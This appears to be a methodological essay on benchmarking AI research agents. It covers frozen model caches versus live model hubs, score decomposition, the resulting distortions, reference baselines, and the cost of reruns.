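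*CORE* (2026) describes tests on three document collections of very different sizes. One test uses the BrowseComp-Plus questions with their original documents. Another uses the same questions with ClimbMix, a web collection that other researchers built independently of the benchmark. ClimbMix has about 553 million documents, over 5,500 times as many as the original collection.

The third uses English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 November 2023, with 232 questions. This is the text equivalent of a dated mirror, though the researchers removed pages with fewer than 200 characters and truncated longer articles to 200,000 characters, which left about 6.1 million documents.

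If a curator chooses models for the cache by going through the test's tasks, the cache's contents can reveal part of the solution. For example, if the cache contains only one model for molecules, an agent with a chemistry task hardly has to decide which model to use. A curator who chooses without looking at the tasks avoids giving this hint, but may leave out a model that a task requires.

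## How a frozen model cache changes what a score means

An agent's score depends on both the agent and the resources it can use. If an evaluator tests two agents a year apart on a live model hub, the resources change along with the agent, and the difference between the scores mixes the two effects. A frozen model cache keeps the resources the same.

### How much of a gain comes from the agent

This table shows invented scores for an old and a new agent using the models available at each date.

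| | Old models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 20 | 26 |
| New agent | 25 | 35 |

On a live hub, the evaluator records 20 in the first year and 35 in the second, a gain of 15. With a cache of the old models, the scores are 20 and 25, a gain of only 5. With 0 for old and 1 for new, the live gain splits into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(a_1,r_1)-S(a_0,r_0) ={}& [S(a_1,r_0)-S(a_0,r_0)] + [S(a_0,r_1)-S(a_0,r_0)] \\
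&+ [S(a_1,r_1)-S(a_1,r_0)-S(a_0,r_1)+S(a_0,r_0)],
\end{aligned}
$$

or 15 = 5 + 6 + 4. The new agent adds 5 points with the old models, and the new models add 6 points for the old agent. The last 4 points are the interaction. The new agent gains 10 points from the new models and the old agent only 6, perhaps because the old agent doesn't know how to train them properly.

Whether the 4 points count as the agent's progress depends on convention. If the evaluator had frozen the new models instead of the old ones, the agent's gain would have been 9 points, because it would have included the interaction. Averaging the two results gives 7 points for the agent and 8 for the resources.

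A frozen cache makes the comparison between agents fair for one set of resources, but the result may not hold for another. Even the agents' ranking can change. If a rival to the new agent scored 27 with the old models and 33 with the new ones, the rival would be two points ahead with one cache and two points behind with the other.

Nobody appears to have published measurements of this interaction for a model cache, but researchers have measured it for other resources. When Chen and colleagues replaced a weak search tool with a better one, GPT-5 gained 14.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model, gained 22.5, which narrowed the gap between them from 41.6 points to 33.3.

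An average over many tasks can also hide effects that differ by type of task. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one on 80 programming tasks. Anthropic's scaffold scored only 1.25 points lower overall, but it was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a separate test. Still, an evaluator who replaces a cache and finds the same average score shouldn't assume that the new models had no effect.

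### Distortions from a frozen cache

A frozen cache can also distort the comparison it is meant to protect. The table lists five ways this could happen and how each would probably affect the measured gain from an older agent to a newer one.

| Distortion | Probable effect on the gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer agents know models that the cache lacks | Too small | Reasoning only |
| A short catalogue makes it easy to choose a model | Too small, if newer agents choose better | Reasoning, and one agent's poor choices on a live hub |
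| The strongest stored model limits what copying it can achieve | Too small among the best agents | Reasoning, and indirect measurements from BOTTLED |
| Stored models have learned the test | Either too small or too large | One measured case, on a live hub |
| Solutions for the cache enter later agents' training data | Too large | Developers train agents on such tasks, but nobody has measured the effect on a frozen cache |

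Because the errors don't all go in the same direction, some may cancel out, but an evaluator can't count on this.

#### Newer agents know newer models

An agent learns which models are good from its training data. An agent trained two years after the cache's cut-off may plan around a model that the cache doesn't have. It may also remember training settings and software commands that suit newer models but fail with the stored ones. An older agent is less likely to have these problems, so newer agents are at a growing disadvantage as the cache ages.

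The disadvantage of a frozen cache may be small, because agents don't always choose recent models when they can. In BOTTLED, Claude Sonnet 5 had access to the live hub and twice chose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 2024 model, even though the newer Qwen3 family was available. An agent that tends to choose older models would lose little if it were limited to a two-year-old cache, but this example covers only one agent on one task.

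The simplest remedy is to tell the agent at the start which models are stored and what the cut-off date is. The evaluator can also measure how long each agent spends looking for missing models and publish it with the score. If newer agents waste much more time this way than older ones, the measured gain is probably smaller than the real one.

#### A short catalogue gives hints

If five of the 30 models in a cache suit the task, an agent that picks at random has a one in six chance of choosing a suitable model. The cache therefore helps agents that choose badly more than agents that choose well.

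If BOTTLED had used a cache without weak models, Sonnet 5 might have scored higher, but the evaluator wouldn't have learned about its poor judgement.

Prompts can give stronger hints than the catalogue. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 tasks from published machine-learning research. One of its scaffolds gives the agent a cache of pretrained models and prompt instructions for using them, and the other offers the same option. This saves the agent time, but an agent told about a model in the prompt has less reason to look for alternatives.

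A curator can make it harder for agents to choose a model by adding plausible but unsuitable ones to the cache, much as Chen and colleagues added misleading documents to their search collection. The evaluator can measure how much a short cache helps by running the same agents with it and with a much larger cache from the same date. Both caches must contain the same good models, so that only the difficulty of finding them differs.

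#### The strongest teacher sets a limit

A small model that an agent trains only to imitate a stored teacher will usually end up somewhat worse than the teacher. Because the cache is frozen, the best teacher in it never improves. As agents get better at distillation, their scores will approach that teacher's score and bunch together.

Distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one, is particularly useful when computing time is short. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, cites the report on Qwen3, in which distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in roughly a tenth of the processor time. This is because the larger model, or teacher, can correct the small model on every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. An agent with ten hours on one processor loses this method if its cache has no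 good teacher.

The Qwen3 method matches the teacher's logits, the numerical scores that a model assigns to each possible next token. An agent can read these if it has the teacher's weights, but many paid services return only text. PostTrainBench's rules don't make clear whether agents may read logits. Rank and colleagues tell their reviewer that agents may run other models but may not investigate those models' internals, and reading logits could count as either.

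For most current agents, though, the teacher's quality is probably not the main obstacle. In BOTTLED, an agent can use its own model as a teacher, but Sonthalia and colleagues found that only 6 of 60 runs reached at least 95% of that model's direct score. Agents can also outperform a teacher by filtering out its mistakes, combining several teachers or training on correct answers from elsewhere. Without the token cut-off, Claude Opus 5 built a detector of machine-written text that beat the model's own direct answers.

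To check whether the cached models have started to limit agents' scores, the evaluator can distil the strongest stored teacher with a simple script and standard settings. If the best agents all score close to the teacher and differ little from each other, the cache needs a stronger teacher.

#### Stored models may have learned the test

A model in the frozen cache may have learned test questions before it was saved. If all agents choose that model, their ranking may still be correct. But if only the newer agents recognise it as strong, their measured improvement over older agents will be too large.

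The cache's cut-off date offers some protection, because a model saved before anyone wrote the test can't have learned its questions unless they came from older sources. This works well for a new test but poorly for PostTrainBench, since two of its target benchmarks, HumanEval and GSM8K, date from 2021. A cache that excluded every model trained after their release would be useless for modern post-training.

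For older tests, the curator can score each stored model on the test and on newly written questions of the same kind. A model that does much better on the old questions may have been trained on the test, though the new questions may also be harder. The curator needs to run this check only once for a frozen cache. On a live hub, users keep uploading new models, so the chance that some were trained on the test grows over time.

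#### Published solutions remain useful

When researchers publish a successful run, they may reveal which stored model to use, which dataset to train it on and which settings work. This advice stays correct indefinitely because the cache is frozen, whereas on a live hub better models would soon make it outdated. Later agents may learn the advice from their training data and can then repeat a known solution without having become better at research.

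Researchers already build systems around post-training tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many such tasks and collect agents' runs on them, so that developers can train the underlying model to do this work. It also lists several methods that raised scores on PostTrainBench. One of them, DataMaster, keeps a shared pool of the resources it finds and a memory of reusable evidence.

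None of this is cheating, and an agent trained on many different tasks may learn a general skill. In the invented example, however, some of the new agent's 5 points could come from remembering what works in that cache, and the score alone wouldn't show how many.

An evaluator could fill a second, private cache with different models of similar quality and run the same agents on both caches. If newer agents have improved much more on the public cache than on the private one, they have probably learned solutions to the public cache. Keeping transcripts private would slow this learning, but outsiders could no longer check the transcripts for cheating.

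### BOTTLED's rule on paid AI calls

Sonthalia and colleagues let an agent call only its own model, so that future agents don't gain simply from a larger pool of models. The available model still differs between agents, because each brings its own. That suits BOTTLED's purpose, because when a newer model produces better labels, the improvement comes from the agent's own capability rather than its resources.

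The rule doesn't cover open models that the agent downloads from the live hub. These models have an advantage over paid ones because the agent can run them on millions of items without using its token budget.

Current results suggest that this path hasn't helped agents much yet. In both of Sonnet 5's runs on the product task, the downloaded model scored below 0.2, while the ten tested models scored 0.426 to 0.510 by answering directly. Part of the gap may come from how Sonnet 5 used the downloaded model. But if a future open model of the same size scored 0.45, an agent could repeat Sonnet 5's simple approach and nearly match the best published result on that task, 0.461, without showing any more skill than Sonnet 5 did.

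This effect probably doesn't change the published ranking of the ten models. They were released between February and September 2026 and the paper appeared in October, so the agents must have had access to much the same hub. The effect becomes a problem when the researchers add later models, as they plan to.

The proxy could then block any model uploaded after a fixed date. This would be hard to do reliably, because an old model can appear on a second site with a new date, and a new model can appear under an old name. Allowing only a fixed list of model versions would be more reliable, but BOTTLED would then have a closed cache and some of the distortions that come with it.

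### Reference scores reached under other conditions

Benchmarks often compare agents' scores with a reference score from human engineers or researchers. Even if a frozen cache gives all agents the same resources, those people may have had very different ones.

#### PostTrainBench's official models

PostTrainBench's reference score of 51.1% is too demanding in some respects, because the developers of the official models had far more processor time and data than the agents get. They also had strong teacher models, at least for Qwen3, the family that two of the four models come from.

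The comparison with official models is too easy in another respect, because their developers weren't training for a single benchmark. Rank and colleagues report that agents beat the official SmolLM3-3B on BFCL, 91% to 84%, and the official Gemma-3-4B on GPQA, 33% to 31%. The GPQA lead is about nine questions out of 448, which could easily be luck, though they call it substantial. They also picked these cases from a large number of runs.

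The meaning of a score also depends on the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6's 23.2% closes 36% of the gap between the untrained base models (7.5%) and the official ones. But the base models reach 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt, and measured from there, it closes only 15% of the gap. The second figure is a better measure of how much the agent added beyond getting the model to answer in the right form.

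The reference score stays at 51.1% while the models on the hub improve. A future agent might beat it by distilling a teacher far better than any the official developers had. This would be a useful result, but it wouldn't mean the agent matched those developers under the conditions they worked in.

A fairer reference would be the scores of people given the same cache, processor and ten hours, as Wijk and colleagues arranged in RE-Bench. A fixed training script, like BOTTLED's baseline, is a cheaper alternative.

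#### Kaggle medals

The medal thresholds in MLE-bench come from competitions that ended years ago. The two main design aims in *MLE-bench* (2024) are to use tasks that represent current machine-learning engineering and to allow comparison with human performance. These aims conflict on old competitions because the human competitors didn't have today's pretrained models.

*MLZero* (2025) notes that the human leaderboards often reflect older hardware and algorithms, and that agents and humans were scored on different splits of the data. It also argues that the benchmark gives agents tidier data than they would normally receive. These differences make a medal rate a poor estimate of how an agent would do against people competing today.

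*Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) measured part of the effect with a system called Agent K, which often used models released after a competition had closed. When the researchers removed every submission that relied on such a model, Agent K still had 7 medals in image competitions and 6 in language competitions. It also had 6 medals in tabular-data competitions held after the release of the three prediction programs it used.

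These medals show that Agent K didn't depend entirely on newer technology. Removing submissions afterwards is harsher than running the agent with only older models, because it might have found another solution with those. But the test is lenient in another way, because Agent K's language model had learned from text written after many of the competitions, perhaps including winners' accounts of their methods. A dated cache can exclude newer checkpoints, but it can't remove this knowledge.

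#### Best published results

AIRS-Bench scores agents against the best published human result for each task. A score of 0 stands for the weakest valid solution and 1 for the published result. Lupidi and colleagues took these results from papers published between 2020 and 2025 and replaced a result when they found a better one. Agents beat the published result on 4 of the 20 tasks.

An agent that beats a result from 2020 with a model from 2024 may have succeeded only because it loaded the newer model. To check this, the evaluator can compare the release date of every checkpoint in the winning solution with the date of the reference result. A win that uses only models older than the reference result is much stronger evidence of a research contribution.

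The way researchers choose which solution to score can also favour the agent. On NatureBench, a set of open scientific problems, Brilliantov and colleagues count how often an agent beats the best published result. Their simple agent does so on 21.7% of tasks with GLM 5.2 and on 26.7% with Kimi K3. But they select the agent's best solution by its hidden test score, which an agent working on a real problem wouldn't know. The rates therefore show how often the agent produced a winning solution at least once, and the solution it would have chosen itself might score worse.

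### When to freeze and when to use a live hub

Evaluators have the strongest reason to freeze a model cache when they want to add new agents to an old ranking. If they test every agent within the same few weeks, a live hub is nearly the same for all of them. *Praxist* (2026) takes this approach on MLE-bench, running all the systems it compares on the same hardware with the same grader. It does not compare its results with the public leaderboard, because the entries there come from different kinds of runs.

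Repeating every old test is expensive. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, published results on MLE-bench almost always differ in the underlying model and the hardware, and researchers rarely rerun older systems. Three attempts at each of the 75 tasks, at 24 hours per attempt, take

$$3 \times 75 \times 24 = 5{,}400 \text{ processor-hours}.$$

At the quoted prices, this costs between $5,400 and about $19,000 per system, not counting AI calls. With a frozen cache, an evaluator can test only the new agent and compare it with the old results, if the software, hardware and time limit also stay the same. Others can repeat the test later to see whether they get the same score.

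Live access is more realistic because a company that automates part of its AI research will give its agents its newest models. In the invented example, the company's gain would therefore be closer to 15 than to 5. Agents may also help build better models that later agents use as teachers, and a frozen cache excludes this feedback loop. These are arguments about what a forecast should include, and no experiment has compared forecasts based on live access with those based on a frozen cache.

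A live score can still mislead a forecaster. Someone who expects another 15 points next year is assuming that open models will keep improving as fast as before, which depends on what their developers release. If those releases stopped, the agent's own progress might add only 5 to 9 points. If the company's agents could use strong internal models instead, the public hub would be a poor guide to their resources.

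Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may catch up with the official models sooner than expected, citing a rise from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 within about six months. But Sonnet is a smaller model than Opus, and the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 6.1 points. Any new teacher models and datasets that appeared on the hub between the tests could account for some of that gain.

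A frozen cache is the better choice for a ranking that has to last several years. An evaluator making a forecast should use a live hub and also run a frozen test, because they can't tell from the live trend alone which part of the progress would continue if the supply of open models changed.

### Running both, refreshing and rerunning

Evaluators can combine the two approaches, and the work required depends on how fully they want to split the gain. The table reuses the invented scores and assumes that the evaluator tested the old agent with the old models in the first year.

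| Tests in the second year | Known scores | What the evaluator can work out |
|---|---|---|
| New agent on the live hub | 20, 35 | A total gain of 15 |
| New agent on the frozen cache | 20, 25 | 5 points from the agent |
| New agent on both | 20, 25, 35 | 5 points from the agent, and 10 from the resources and the interaction together |
| Both agents on both | 20, 25, 26, 35 | 5 from the agent, 6 from the resources and 4 from the interaction |

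Running the new agent under both conditions takes one extra test and provides most of the useful information. To divide the remaining 10 points, the evaluator also has to run the old agent with the new models.

Live tests are hard to repeat, so the evaluator could save a new numbered cache on a set date each year and use it instead of the live hub. Announcing the dates in advance prevents the curator from choosing a moment that favours a particular agent. The evaluator should keep using the old cache for at least one more round, or no agent will have scores on both caches.

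#### Linking the old and new versions

When the cache changes, the evaluator can rerun a few older agents to see how much their scores rise. One agent's gain may not be the right correction for another agent's old score. In the example, the old agent gains 6 points from the new models and the new agent gains 10. Rerunning a weak agent and a strong one shows whether their gains are similar enough to use a single correction. If the gains differ greatly, the evaluator should publish separate rankings for the two cache versions.

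The older agents must still exist. This is easier to ensure if they run on open-weight models, as in the tests by Brilliantov and colleagues. For a commercial model, the evaluator should at least record the exact version. For example, when Arjmandi requested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied a version dated 23 April 2026.

Another reason PostTrainBench's planned updates will need reruns is that new base models will change the weights in the average as well as the starting scores. An agent could therefore score 23% on two versions despite doing quite different amounts of useful training on each.

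#### Cost and chance

Rank and colleagues estimate that a PostTrainBench run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $600 to $750 in AI calls, plus up to $840 for processor time. Testing two similarly priced agents three times on each of two caches would take 12 runs and cost up to about $19,000.

Three runs may be too few to measure the interaction. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation *σ*, and the evaluator makes *n* independent runs for each of the four combinations, the standard errors are

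$$\text{SE}_{\text{agent}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The leading agents on PostTrainBench have standard deviations of about two points. With three runs per combination, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the agent's gain and 2.3 points for the interaction. A gain of 5 points would be fairly clear, but chance could easily produce an interaction of 4 points. Reducing the interaction's standard error to one point would take 16 runs per combination and cost about $100,000.

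Running a fixed script is a much cheaper way to track improvements in the resources. An evaluator could run BOTTLED's baseline each year with the best teacher and small model then available. Because the script stays the same, any reliable rise in the score would come from the resources. At September 2026 prices, the five million tokens for the current teacher cost less than two dollars.

The script can help an evaluator decide when a new cache is worthwhile. If the script scores about the same with this year's models as with the stored ones, the evaluator can probably put off the refresh. If it scores much higher with this year's models, rerunning the older agents becomes more important. However, the script can't measure the interaction, and an agent may use new models in ways that the script doesn't.
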